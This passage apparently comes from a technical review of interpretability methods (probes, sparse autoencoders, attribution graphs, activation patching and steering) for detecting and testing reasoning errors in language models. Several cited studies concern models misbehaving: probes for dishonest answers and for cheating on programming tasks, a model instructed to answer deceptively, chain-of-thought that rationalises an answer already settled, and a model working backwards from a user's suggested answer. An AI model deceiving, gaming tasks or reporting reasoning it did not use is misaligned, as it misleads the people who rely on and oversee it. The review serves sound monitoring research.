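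They compared two imaginary practitioners, one of whom could also use SAE probes. For each task, both chose the method that did best on validation data. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner with SAE probes chose them for 14 of the 113 tasks and had a slightly lower average AUROC on test data than the other practitioner. SAE probes gained no advantage when the training set was cut to as few as two examples or when one class was made as rare as 5%. When the researchers randomly changed up to half of the training labels, an SAE probe did no better than logistic regression on raw states.

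Logistic regression on raw states also generally outperformed the SAE probe across eight tasks where the test data differed from the training data, such as by being in another language. But the names of the features helped explain some failures. One probe for the phrase "living room" relied partly on a feature for scientific equipment. When Kantamneni and colleagues reduced that probe from eight features to the one for mentions of living rooms, its AUROC on the altered test set rose by 0.024.

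Errors in reasoning can be much rarer than 5%. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) trained probes to detect spam and dishonest answers, using one to ten positive examples and hundreds or thousands of negative ones. These included linear probes, SAE probes with 1,024 features, and probes that learn which tokens to weight. Using all the negative examples, instead of discarding most of them to balance the classes, raised the average AUROC of the five best probes by 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on dishonesty. The benefit almost disappeared with 50 or more positive examples.

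These averages combine different kinds of probe, so they don't show whether SAE features or raw states work better. They are still relevant to the CRV comparison. Zhao and colleagues had more than 1,800 wrong arithmetic steps, so the rarity of errors alone probably doesn't explain a linear probe's AUROC of 0.542, unless wrong steps are far harder to recognise than spam or dishonesty.

*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk et al., 2025) compares the two inputs on a task closer to checking reasoning, finding unsupported content in answers that LLaMA-2 7B based on supplied documents. The table gives AUROC on the RAGTruth dataset and after transfer to SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions.

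| Test | Raw states, logistic regression | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth, answering questions | 0.690 | 0.711 |
| RAGTruth, turning data into text | 0.656 | 0.639 |
| RAGTruth, summarising | 0.638 | 0.618 |
| RAGTruth, all tasks together | 0.795 | 0.711 |
| Trained on RAGTruth, tested on SQuAD | 0.514 | 0.485 |

Neither input was consistently better within a task, and both were close to guessing on SQuAD. The result for all tasks together needs particular care because about 86% of the data-to-text answers contained unsupported content, compared with about half of the others. A rule that flagged only the data-to-text answers, and all of them, had an AUROC of 0.712, which matches the SAE classifier without using hidden states. Dubanowska and colleagues therefore recommend checking detectors against simple rules. A detector for reasoning errors may just be learning which kinds of step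 tend to go wrong, so it could be checked against a rule based only on whether a step is a calculation, a restatement or a conclusion.

### No test of all four signals

No published study appears to run all four signals on one dataset. Zhao and colleagues tested three of them and left out a classifier on SAE features. Yang and colleagues compared different kinds of SAE features, and Kim and colleagues compared probes with attention-based measures.

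Some researchers instead combine signals. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) tracks how a probe's score changes during the reasoning and trains classifiers on the sequence of scores, rather than on the hidden states themselves. In the pencil trace, the earlier probe's scores are 1, 1, 0 and 2. The last score wrongly suggests a correct step, but the drop and sudden rise might still indicate an error if errors in other traces followed the same pattern. When tested on new kinds of problems and subjects, the classifiers beat a static probe in 38 of 49 cases. Fluctuations in the score mattered most for mathematical errors, and its final level mattered most for harmful content.

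The missing four-way test would not require a new dataset, because Zhao and colleagues released their labelled steps and transcoders. Other researchers could train one classifier on the features' activations, another on the full graphs and a third on the path across layers, then compare all three with well-tuned probes.

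## What happens when researchers intervene on a signal

A probe's success at predicting errors is weak evidence of what causes them, because probing changes nothing inside the model. Joshi and colleagues sort evidence into three kinds, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl: associations, the effects of interventions, and counterfactuals, which concern what would have happened in the same case under a different intervention. Evidence of one kind does not justify a claim of the next. If changing a hidden state makes a model refuse requests, researchers can conclude that the change causes refusals on the prompts they tested, but not that they have found the model's refusal mechanism.

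### Five levels of evidence

Most studies of reasoning steps involve only associations and interventions, so comparing the studies requires a finer scale. The table applies five levels to the question of whether the hidden state of step 2 in the pencil trace ("4 × 6 = 24") supplies the 24 that the model writes in step 3.

| Level | Finding | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | A probe can read "24" from the state | The model may not use what the probe reads |
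| Predicted effect | The gradient implies that changing the state would make "24" less likely in step 3 | The model may not respond in proportion to the change |
| Removal | Deleting a direction from the state makes "24" less likely | The deletion may damage the state in general |
| Matched replacement | A state from a version with five boxes makes "24" less likely | The two states may differ in more than the product |
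| Specific prediction | The same replacement makes the model write "30", and equivalent changes work on new problems | The model may work differently on other tasks |

Steering belongs at the same level as removal because adding a direction can also put the model in a state it would never reach by itself.

Researchers use gradients when they have too many components to test one by one. The usual method is attribution patching, which estimates the effect of replacing a state without running the replacement. If M is the output score, a the original state and δ the difference between the new state and the old one, then

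true effect = M(a + δ) − M(a)

estimated effect = ∇M(a)·δ

For example, if M is x² and x changes from 1 to 3, the true effect is 8. The gradient at 1 is 2, so the estimate is 2 × 2 = 4. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared estimates with true effects for 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects. On Llama 3.1 8B, the average error was about 20% on two tasks and 53% on factual questions.

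Zhang and Wang correct the estimate by adding a second-order term, ½δᵀHδ, where H contains the second derivatives of M. In the example this term is 4, which makes the estimate exact. A version that divides the change into five smaller ones reduced the error for Llama from 20% to 4% on a task about choosing the right name, but only from 53% to 49% on factual questions. The ratio of the second-order term to the original estimate can also help identify unreliable estimates, since the error may be as large as the estimate when the ratio is near 1. One attention head in GPT-2, with a ratio of 1.32, ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by its estimated effect.

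Researchers also rely on linear estimates when they use edges in attribution graphs to predict what the original model will do. Zhang and Wang mainly tested attention heads and neurons, so the error rates they found may not apply to transcoder features.

### What an intervention needs as a control

Any large enough change to a hidden state will affect the output, so researchers compare their direction with random directions of the same length. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) used five random directions for each comparison. The steering directions had an average standardised effect of 4.94 beyond the random ones, and this figure barely changed with the choice of random direction. But when the researchers swapped which answer symbol stood for which meaning, the average effect was about zero. A direction can therefore have a much larger effect than random directions, and that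 effect can still depend on how the model has to write its answer.

A dose series tests whether a stronger intervention has a larger effect, and a coherence check tests whether the model still writes sensible text. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) used both when steering a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. The test messages came from users who wanted recognition rather than feedback. The model responded as they wanted in 65% of cases without steering, 82% at half strength and 98% at full strength. At one and a half times full strength, the text became incoherent, and the researchers excluded the result. They also excluded layers and strengths at which steering in opposite directions did not have opposite effects as expected, so the results come from a favourable setting rather than a typical one.

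Matched replacement avoids some of these problems because the new state comes from a real run, but replacing only part of a state can still mislead. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, points out that a patch can reproduce an output through components that are normally dormant. Suppose a state has two numbers, only the second of which can affect the output, and the state is (0,0) in one run and (2,0) in another. Patching from the second run into the first along only the direction (1,1)/√2 produces (1,1). The second number is now 1, so the output changes through a route the model does not use in either run.

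A further problem arises when researchers patch one component at a time and then combine the results. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, show how this can miss an interaction. Suppose component A has the value a = 1 and component B computes b = 2a, so b is normally 2. Changing A to 3 makes B 6, while changing B to 5 leaves A at 1. Now suppose that the output includes the term

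(a − 1)(b − 2a)

This term is 0 in both experiments, so neither can detect it. If researchers set A to 3 and B to 5 together, the term becomes −2. Researchers can detect it by measuring B's effect twice, once with A unchanged and once with A altered. Kadu and colleagues did this for two connected attention heads in GPT-2 small. Changing the earlier head altered the later head's effect by a median of only 2.62% of its typical size, so the separate measurements could be combined fairly safely here. They treat the result as exploratory. Because reasoning steps build on one another, a similar check would be useful before adding up the effects of patching each step alone.

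### ChainSearch: three kinds of correctness direction

Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, carried out an unusually thorough search for a direction that makes a model reason correctly. They trained a model with four layers and 3 million parameters to play an arithmetic game called ChainSearch. The model was small enough for them to test almost every location in it.

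The model receives six numbers and a target, and has to reach the target by combining numbers. In one example the numbers are 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75, and the target is 425. The model might first write 6 × 75 = 450, which leaves 3, 10, 10, 50 and 450. If it abandons this attempt, it writes BACK, which restores the original numbers. It can then write 10 × 50 = 500 and 500 − 75 = 425. Finally, it writes the whole solution as one expression.

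The researchers first trained the model on about 7 million random, mostly aimless searches, then on about 808,000 solutions from a search algorithm. The model solved 71% of new problems, which left enough failures to study. No target appeared in both the training and test data, because problems with the same target often have nearly identical solutions.

Each step has two correctness labels. Reachability records whether the model can still reach the target from the current numbers without going back. Final-answer correctness records whether the finished expression equals the target. In the example, the model could go on from 6 × 75 = 450 by adding 3, 10, 10 and 50 to make 73. That would leave only 73 and 450, which cannot make 425, so the step would be labelled unreachable. The final answer could still be correct if the model then went back.

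Nwadike and colleagues built directions in three ways:

- **Probe:** the weights of a linear probe trained to predict one of the labels.
- **Mean difference:** the average state for correct cases minus the average state for incorrect ones.
- **Direct optimisation:** a vector v that they trained to make a correct final expression as likely as possible when added to the state, with the model's own weights frozen.

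For direct optimisation, the objective was

v* = argmin_v Σ L(M(h + v), answer)

where L is the cross-entropy loss on the tokens of a correct answer, plus a small penalty on the length of v. This method used only final-answer correctness, because the model never outputs a prediction of reachability that could be optimised.

The probes predicted final-answer correctness with an AUROC that was above chance early in the trace and reached about 0.94 by the end. The late figure is less impressive because the model has by then written much or all of its answer. Limiting the test to traces with at most eight uses of BACK gave a similar curve, so long searches with many uses of BACK did not explain the rise. In the attention heads, directions from the probes and mean differences stayed similar from one token to the next within a move.

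Steering did not clearly improve accuracy. The researchers chose settings on validation problems, then ran 256 or 512 test problems with and without steering. In the tests on attention heads, no setting corrected more than 5 of 256 answers. If the model made its usual share of errors, about 74 of those answers were wrong without steering. Mean differences corrected 5 answers and made 4 right answers wrong. The corresponding counts were 5 and 3 for direct optimisation, and 3 and 7 for probe directions applied to all 22 heads. These tests could have missed a gain of one percentage point, but would have shown a large one.

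In control tests, randomly chosen heads did about as well as the heads that best separated correct from incorrect cases, and reversing a direction did not reliably reverse its effect. Steering at more points in the trace mainly turned more correct answers wrong. Stronger steering changed more answers, both from wrong to right and from right to wrong, but the researchers tried each strength on only 16 problems. The interventions did change how much the model wrote, how often it used BACK and whether its final expression was readable.

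### Does the result carry over to larger models?

ChainSearch shows that researchers cannot always steer a model with a property they can decode. It is much weaker evidence that larger models have no useful correctness direction, because the ChainSearch model learned one game by imitating solutions, while a large language model has also learned general habits, such as checking a calculation, that a fixed direction might trigger.

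Steering may also be particularly hard in this game. The right move depends on the six numbers and the target, so a single vector added to every problem cannot specify a move such as "multiply 10 by 50". Even if a state indicates that a search is going badly, it may not contain the move that would fix it.

Still, two studies of language models found something similar. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested seven ways of choosing a direction in models that pass their hidden states through the same layers repeatedly. None consistently improved success on new questions. One trained adapter's reward rose during training, but in a very small test of 12 new tasks, the adapter did no better than a random direction of the same size.

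In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a probe's confidence that a medical answer was wrong did not correlate with the effect of steering on that answer (r = −0.002). Although steering did not help, erasing the decodable information lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, so the model was probably using at least some of what the researchers erased.

A probe's weights can be a poor steering direction because some of them may serve only to cancel noise. Suppose the first number in a state is a correctness signal plus noise, and the second is the same noise. The best probe has weights (1,−1), because subtraction cancels the noise. Correct and incorrect states differ on average only in the first number, so steering with (1,−1) also changes a number that has nothing to do with correctness. This cannot fully explain the ChainSearch result, because steering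 with mean differences failed there too.

### Copying a chain of thought into a direct answer

Patching can use a different state for every question, which avoids the limits of a single fixed vector. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026, *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*) ran each GSM8K problem twice, once with a prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning and once with a prompt asking for only the answer. They then copied the hidden state of one reasoning token into the last position of the direct-answer prompt, at the same layer, and let the model continue.

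Llama 3.1 8B solved 84.6% of the problems with a chain of thought and 8.7% without one. For 99.5% of the problems, at least one patch produced the right answer, including many where the original chain of thought had failed. This criterion is easy to meet, because a problem could have thousands of combinations of token and layer. When the researchers replaced the states behind successful patches with random vectors of the same length, 20.7% of the patches still worked, so most, but not all, of the successes depended on what the state contained.

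The text the model wrote after a patch suggests what the state supplied. The model was right 62.5% of the time when it wrote out full reasoning, but only 10.8% of the time when it gave just an answer, which was little better than without a patch. States from the first quarter of the reasoning worked best, and led to full reasoning more than twice as often as states from the last quarter. When the model had enough room to write, copying the state from a single early location let it solve 80% of the problems.

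Mehrafarin and colleagues conclude that early states hold information for solving the task. But an early state may mainly switch the model from answering directly to reasoning in writing, after which it solves the problem as it normally would. This explanation fits the finding that words such as verbs worked better than the numbers in a calculation (41.8% against 13.2% for the numbers being combined). Copying early states from a different problem would help distinguish the two explanations, because those states could prompt written reasoning but could not contain the right calculation.

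### Predicting which patches will work

In a follow-up from November 2026, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas applied this patching to 25 tasks and trained probes to predict which states would recover the right answer. On new questions from the same task, the probes had an average AUROC of 0.84 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.80 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Early states work more often, so the probes might have learned only position. To test this, the researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position and retrained the probes, and the AUROC fell to 0.55 and 0.53. Probes tested on a different task from the one they were trained on did better than chance in 587 of 600 task pairs, but their average AUROC was only 0.66 and 0.63.

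The label in this study comes from an intervention, but the probe's success is still a correlation. The probe can predict a state's effect, but this doesn't show that the direction in its weights produces the effect. The median cosine similarity between the probe's weights and the estimated difference between the two groups of states was only 0.30 for Llama and 0.23 for Qwen.

Mehrafarin and Konstas therefore built a separate direction for each question from the average of its recovering states, c⁺, and of its failed states, c⁻:

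d = c⁺ − 0.5c⁻

They turned the last state of the direct-answer prompt to point along d, keeping its length the same. They did this once, before the model wrote anything. For example, if d is (1,1,1) and the original state is (2,2,1), which has length 3, the new state is (1.73,1.73,1.73). The table gives average accuracy over the 25 tasks.

| Condition | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
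| Direct answer | 46% | 52% |
| Full chain of thought | 69% | 77% |
| Rotated to the recovering average | 80% | 82% |
| Rotated to d | 85% | 86% |
| Rotated to the failed average | 9% | 16% |
| Rotated to the average d for the task | 46% | 50% |

With d, the models wrote about 19 tokens per question, compared with 197 for Llama's chain of thought and 245 for Qwen's. Turning Llama's state further raised accuracy from 54% at a quarter of the way to 71% at half and 85% at three-quarters. Beyond the full rotation, accuracy fell slightly. Varying the length of the new state between half and four times that of d made little difference.

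However, the method requires knowing the right answer in advance. For each question, the researchers tried an average of 185 patches on Llama, marked those that gave the right answer and built d from them. On a yes-or-no question where the answer is "yes", the recovering states may just push the model towards "yes". Qwen's results on a yes-or-no task about judging causes are consistent with this. The probe could barely predict which patches would work (AUROC 0.52), yet the question-specific directions raised accuracy from 56% to 86%. The failed average is also not a neutral comparison, because the researchers selected its states for giving wrong answers. A better control would use recovering states from another question with the same answer.

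This objection is weaker for calculations. On multi-step arithmetic, d raised Llama's accuracy from nearly 0% to 82%, and the model wrote an average of 55 tokens of working rather than only a result. Part of that gain probably came from getting the model to show any working, since the average direction for the whole task also raised accuracy to 48%. On most other tasks, the average direction did not help. Using a model to predict d from the question alone did not improve on direct answers either, so these directions are not yet a practical way to shorten reasoning.

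### Does the answer depend on the written step?

*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* combines probes with a test on the text itself. The researchers altered one reasoning step, for example changing "15 × 2 = 30" to "15 × 2 = 32", and deleted everything after it. They then measured the margin, which is the gap between the score of the correct answer's first token and that of the highest-scoring alternative, divided by a constant that makes models comparable. Their measure is the percentage of the margin that disappears:

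NLDD = 100 × (clean margin − altered margin) / |clean margin|

If the margin falls from 4 to 1, NLDD is 75. If it rises to 6, NLDD is −50, meaning the model has become more confident in the right answer. The researchers tested bracket matching (Dyck-n), logic puzzles about invented creatures (PrOntoQA) and GSM8K, with 100 examples of each.

| Model | Dyck-n | PrOntoQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.0 | 20.6 | 96.7 |
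| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 9.5 | 84.3 | 96.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 12.5 | −52.5 | 61.5 |

The values above match both of the paper's results tables, but its text swaps the PrOntoQA scores of Llama and DeepSeek. With intact reasoning, all three models answered at least 99% of the PrOntoQA questions correctly. Accuracy therefore did not reveal that DeepSeek's confidence depended heavily on its reasoning, while Gemma's rose when the researchers damaged its reasoning. The researchers conclude that Gemma's chain of thought rationalises an answer the model had already computed.

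That conclusion is uncertain because the altered trace is also shorter. A large drop could come from the missing steps rather than the wrong number, and a small drop could mean that the earlier steps were already enough. Deleting the later steps without altering anything would separate these effects. The researchers acknowledge the problem and suggest replacing steps instead of cutting the trace.

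They also define a "reasoning horizon", the step where damage has the largest average effect, and report that it lies 70% to 85% of the way through the chain. Their results table gives a wider range. The horizon was step 5 or 6 of 8 on GSM8K and step 9 or 11 of 12 on Dyck-n. On PrOntoQA, it was step 11 of 16 for Gemma but the last step for Llama and DeepSeek, which left no later reasoning whose influence could decay.

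On Dyck-n, a probe could read the number of open brackets from Gemma's states with 82% accuracy, although Gemma got none of the final answers right. The researchers see this as information that the model has but cannot use. However, each step states the number in words, as in "stack depth is 2", so the probe may only be reading a copy of the text. That number also doesn't determine the answer, which depends on the type of the last open bracket. The result is a correlation, because the researchers altered the text but never the direction that the probe had found.

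The researchers also measured how direct the path across tokens was. Directness fell steadily through Llama's reasoning but hardly changed in Gemma or DeepSeek. They interpret Gemma's steady directness as a sign that the answer was settled in advance. But directness was just as steady in DeepSeek, whose answers depended strongly on the reasoning.

### Changing how a model reasons is easier than making it right

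Interventions often change the form of the reasoning without improving the answer. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) suppressed a feature for verifying an answer from several perspectives in R1-Distill-Llama-8B. On AIME 2024, this behaviour became about 30% less frequent, and the average trace shortened from 14,000 to 12,000 tokens. Accuracy fell from 46.7% to 43.3%, but this is a difference of one problem in 30, and the test is too small to establish an effect on correctness.

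Changing a feature can lower accuracy even if that feature was not responsible for the reasoning. When Ma and colleagues amplified one feature in Gemma-3-12B-Instruct, accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 26.7% to 10.0%. Disrupting the model's state or causing badly formatted answers could also produce such a fall. A single accuracy figure is therefore less informative than a report of the output's length, its coherence, and how many answers changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong.

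The table places each signal by its best causal evidence, with effects on form and content separated from effects on correctness.

| Signal | Form or content of the output | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Removal or steering: a dose-dependent effect on the type of reply, outside reasoning tasks | Removal: lower accuracy in a medical model. Steering brought no consistent improvement |
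| SAE features | Removal or steering: fewer or more reflection steps, depending on strength | Removal or steering: gains of a few problems on small benchmarks |
| Attribution graph | Specific prediction: feature swaps changed the named capital as intended, without a chain of thought | Removal or steering: two corrected calculations |
| Trajectory geometry | Correlation | Steering towards an ideal path: gains on longer problems, without a random-direction control |

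Attribution graphs reach the highest level in the table, but mainly on short factual prompts. For reasoning steps, their best support comes from a few case studies, such as one in which Claude 3.5 Haiku worked backwards from a user's suggested answer. Steering a trajectory towards an ideal path changes the hidden states themselves, so its success does not show that geometric properties such as directness or curvature have any effect of their own.

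The strongest intervention on written reasoning steps used none of the four signals. When Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane copied the hidden states of a whole step from a matched run, Qwen3-4B usually switched to the answer they had predicted. Because they replaced every number in those states, the experiment does not show which directions carried the information.

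## When the signals agree and when they diverge

Two signals can predict the same property equally well and still depend on different parts of a model's computation. Researchers can check this by computing both signals on the same prompts, changing the hidden states, and seeing which signal changes and whether the output changes with it. Three studies from 2026 make such comparisons. One compares a probe with an attribution graph, another compares a probe with SAE features, and the third compares the length of the hidden state with SAE features. Only the third uses written reasoning.

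### A graph that explains a probe

An attribution graph normally explains why a model gave one token a high score. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, build graphs that explain a probe's score instead. Their method, Concept-Targeted Attribution, changes only the target of the graph. If θ is the probe's direction and x_ℓ is the hidden state at layer ℓ, the target is

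S = θ·x_ℓ

and the graph estimates how much each feature raised or lowered S on one prompt.

At step 3 of the pencil trace, feature A has an edge of 2 to the earlier probe's score and an edge of 0 to the next word's score, so it belongs only to the probe's graph. Feature D has edges of −2 and 2 to the same two scores, so it belongs to both graphs. Removing A changes the state from (2,1,1) to (0,1,1), which lowers the probe's score from 0 to −2 but leaves the word's score at 2.

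Palit and colleagues looked for the same separation in Gemma-2-2B, with probes for toxicity, sentiment, truthfulness and "reasoning". Each probe's direction is the average state for positive examples minus the average for negative ones. For each of 50 prompts per concept, they built one graph for the probe's score and one for the next token. They then separately removed three sets of features: those found only in the probe's graph, those found only in the token's graph, and those found in both. The table gives the average probe score and, in brackets, the share of prompts on which the most likely next token changed.

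| Concept | Original score | Without probe-only features | Without token-only features | Without shared features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 102.5 | 41.3 (0%) | 101.8 (100%) | 36.5 (38%) |
| Sentiment | 28.3 | −12.1 (0%) | 28.7 (100%) | 0.6 (30%) |
| Truthfulness | 41.9 | 29.8 (25%) | 41.8 (100%) | 2.9 (67%) |
| Reasoning | −21.4 | −16.4 (0%) | −20.9 (92%) | −11.2 (17%) |

The separation is clear for toxicity and sentiment. Truthfulness is a partial exception, because removing the probe-only features lowered the score by only 29% and changed the output on a quarter of the prompts. The shared features mattered much more, so the model seems to use some of the same features to represent truth and to choose its next word.

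The "reasoning" concept, which contrasts multi-hop questions that require combining several facts with single-hop questions that require only one, is also unusual. The probe's score was negative on all the test prompts, and removing probe-only features raised it. Palit and colleagues take the negative score to mean that the probe was detecting an absence of reasoning. But they classify prompts by comparing the score with the midpoint between the two classes' averages, not with zero, so the sign alone does not establish this. The probe may also respond to the form of the question. One feature, which appeared in 71 of the multi-hop graphs and none of the single-hop ones, was active on comparisons such as "formal or casual".

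Some of the separation follows from how Palit and colleagues chose the features. Pruning drops a feature from a graph if its estimated influence on the target is small, so the probe-only features already had little estimated influence on the next token. If the token's graph includes layers after the probe, features in those layers cannot change the probe's score. The token-only sets were also 1.8 to 4.2 times as large as the probe-only sets, and the researchers do not report removing random sets of the same size.

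Llama-3.2-1B, a smaller model, gave similar results for the output but not for the probe. Removing token-only features changed the next token on every prompt, and removing probe-only features never did. But the truthfulness score barely moved, probably because that probe was only 55% accurate and had about 11 features of its own. The sentiment score went from −0.47 to 2.40, which the paper describes as a reduction in magnitude, although the new score is about five times as far from zero.

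### Predicting a probe's accuracy from its graph

Palit and colleagues also tested whether a graph's structure indicates how accurate the probe is. They built graphs for every layer and concept in Gemma-2-2B, and averaged 35 statistics, such as density and the strongest edge, over 100 prompts. A gradient boosting model used these averages to predict each probe's accuracy. The rank correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was 0.91, compared with 0.08 for a baseline that used only the layer. For toxicity, layers with more accurate probes had graphs in which a few strongly active features carried most of the influence.

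The 0.91 may be too optimistic because, from roughly the middle of the model onwards, graphs at neighbouring layers shared about 90% of their features, and one layer could be in the training data while its neighbour was in the test data. In a harder test that left out a whole concept, the correlation was still 0.93 to 0.95 for sentiment and reasoning in Gemma, but between −0.74 and 0.48 in Llama. The method as tested also needs a probe to supply the graph's target, and that probe needs labels, although the paper suggests that graph structure could indicate how well a layer represents a concept without using a probe.

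For toxicity, the features in a graph predicted the probe's score on individual prompts well, with a rank correlation of up to 0.86. Most of this predictive power came from two first-layer features that respond to insults and slurs. For reasoning, the features explained at most 14% of the variance in the score. A probe and a sparse dictionary may therefore agree most closely when a few words are enough to identify the concept. The prediction used only whether each feature was present, so it could have missed information in how strongly the feature was active.

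### Splitting a truth probe into SAE features

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) compared the features that a probe reads with those that affect the model's answer. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer deceptively and gave it factual statements to label "True" or "False", so the experiment tested one-word answers rather than steps in a chain of thought. At layer 20, the probe separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98.

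The researchers ranked the 16,384 features of an SAE in two ways:

alignment with the probe: |w·dᵢ|

sensitivity of the answer: average of |∂M/∂zᵢ|

Here w is the probe's direction, dᵢ is the feature's direction, zᵢ is its activation, and M is the score for "True" minus the score for "False". The two rankings shared 12 of their top 100 features, compared with 0.6 expected by chance. The overlap was between 11% and 14% for lists of 16 to 200 features.

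Removing 54 shared features flipped 27% of the answers, compared with about 6% for features that ranked high only for the probe and 1% for random features. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time. The gap between shared and probe-only features was smaller when the researchers chose the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. Removing shared features then flipped 12.2% of answers, and removing probe-only features flipped 8.5%.

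The next table compares sets of 16 features. The last column is the relative change in the probe's score.

| Features removed | Answers flipped | Change in probe score |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by contribution to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Shared by the two rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest sensitivity | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

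The set in the first row changed both the answers and the probe's score the most. Tiwari and colleagues found it by training a sparse mask to rebuild the probe's score from each feature's activation times its alignment. The pencil trace shows how this product differs from alignment alone. Feature D is the most aligned with the earlier probe (|w·d| = 1.41, against 1 for the others), but it is inactive at step 2, so it contributes nothing to the score there and removing it has no effect.

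Removing the probe's entire direction flipped 18.1% of answers, so the direction also has a causal effect of its own. The study is therefore better evidence against choosing features by their alignment than against probes in general. The shared features did not control honesty either. In a test on 800 statements, removing 16 of these features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The model had answered "True" 89% of the time, which explains some of the imbalance, but a "True" answer was still almost three times as likely to flip as a "False" one.

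A probe and an SAE can also disagree for technical reasons. Tiwari and colleagues trained a logistic regression probe with different amounts of regularisation. Its training accuracy was always at least 98%, but as regularisation increased, the overlap between its 30 most important features and those of the unregularised probe fell from 0.62 to 0.07. The features a probe seems to use may therefore depend on a setting that hardly affects its training accuracy.

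In one study of Qwen3-8B, an SAE's reconstruction preserved only 26% of the margin of a probe for cheating on programming tasks. The other 74% was in the reconstruction error. Removing the SAE features most aligned with the probe changed about a third of its predictions from the reconstruction, but almost none of its predictions from the original state. Researchers should therefore run a probe on the reconstruction before they use SAE features to explain it.

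### Comparing the hidden state's length with SAE features

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *The Tell-Tale Norm*, propose a much simpler signal of reasoning, the length, or norm, of the hidden state:

‖h‖ = √(h₁² + h₂² + … + h_d²)

In the pencil trace, the norms are 1, 2.24, 2.45 and 4.24. They rise at every step, so we cannot tell from these four steps whether the norm measures reasoning or position.

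The researchers trained an SAE for each layer of several Qwen3 and Llama models. They defined reasoning features as those whose average activation rose most between answers written without reasoning and answers written with it. Across layers, the norm had a rank correlation of 0.84 to 0.88 with the activation of these features. In the last quarter of the layers, it also correlated with the entropy of the model's next-token prediction (0.52 to 0.67).

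They give a mathematical reason to expect this agreement. If the features are at right angles, each has length 1, and the SAE rebuilds the state well, then

‖h‖² ≈ Σ zᵢ²

At step 3 of the pencil trace, A and D have activations of 2 and 1.41. Their squares add up to 6, the squared length of (2,1,1). But the sum includes every feature, even those unrelated to reasoning. To link the norm to reasoning features, the researchers assume that the other features are about equally active with and without reasoning, so any growth in the norm must come from reasoning features.

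The correlation across layers is also weaker evidence than it looks, because each layer adds to the residual stream. The norm therefore tends to grow with depth, and a state with a larger norm produces larger SAE activations if its direction stays the same. In their plots, Zhang, Ding and colleagues divide the activations by those from answers without reasoning, which should remove some of this effect. A comparison with randomly chosen features, or with states rescaled to the same norm, would test whether the norm correlates with reasoning features in particular.

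The agreement was looser for individual tokens. In Qwen3-8B, the tokens with high norms only partly overlapped with those with high feature activations, although both sets shifted from content words at layer 20 towards words such as "if" and "but" at layer 30. The researchers explain that the norm measures only magnitude, while a feature also has a direction. A token can have a high norm for reasons unrelated to reasoning, or activate a reasoning feature without having an especially high norm.

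The researchers also compared peaks in the norm with mutual information and information gain, two measures that earlier work used to find important reasoning tokens. Many of the main peaks lined up in the plotted examples. Some norm peaks coincided with negative information gain, which they suggest may reflect trial and error. If a peak counts as agreement whether information gain is positive or negative, the comparison is unlikely to show disagreement. It would be more informative with a fixed rule for matching peaks and an estimate of how many would match by chance.

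An intervention gives more direct evidence that states with high norms matter. The researchers multiplied the states with the highest norms by 0.1 in the last quarter of the layers. When they did this to 1% of tokens, Qwen3-14B's accuracy on the science questions of GPQA fell from 58.8% to 11.4%, compared with 46.8% when they suppressed random tokens. The difference was much smaller in R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which scored 47.6% with the highest-norm tokens suppressed and 48.6% with random tokens suppressed.

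This test does not establish that the states carry reasoning. Multiplying a long vector by 0.1 removes more than multiplying a short one does, and some long states may be necessary for writing any coherent text. In one of the paper's examples, suppressing 91 of 2,048 tokens turned the model's writing into repeated fragments. Removing the same length from the random states, and repeating the test on tasks that require no reasoning, would help rule out these explanations.

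### When a decodable property has no effect

The signals most often disagree when a probe can decode a property but intervening on it gives no evidence that the model uses it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) notes a parallel in human vision. Researchers can decode an object's category from much of the visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorise the object.

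One possible cause is that the model has already used the information. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision transformers that count objects in images. In the final layer, the count could still be decoded from the object tokens, but patching them no longer affected the answer. If this explanation is right, patching the same tokens at earlier layers should affect the answer. Another possible cause is that the model has a second copy of the information elsewhere. In that case, patching both copies together should have an effect that neither patch has alone.

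The state may also matter even when the probe's direction does not. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) studied models that solve puzzles through repeated internal updates instead of written steps. Linear probes decoded many properties of the puzzles, but removing the probes' directions had weak effects or did about as much damage as random controls. Replacing one of the model's two internal states with a state from another run, however, destroyed 43% to 56% of the valid paths from the fourth update onwards. The same may be true in ChainSearch, where correctness was decodable early in the trace but the probe's direction may not be the best one for steering. If replacing the whole state has an effect and removing the probe's direction does not, researchers should look for other directions before concluding that the property is unused.

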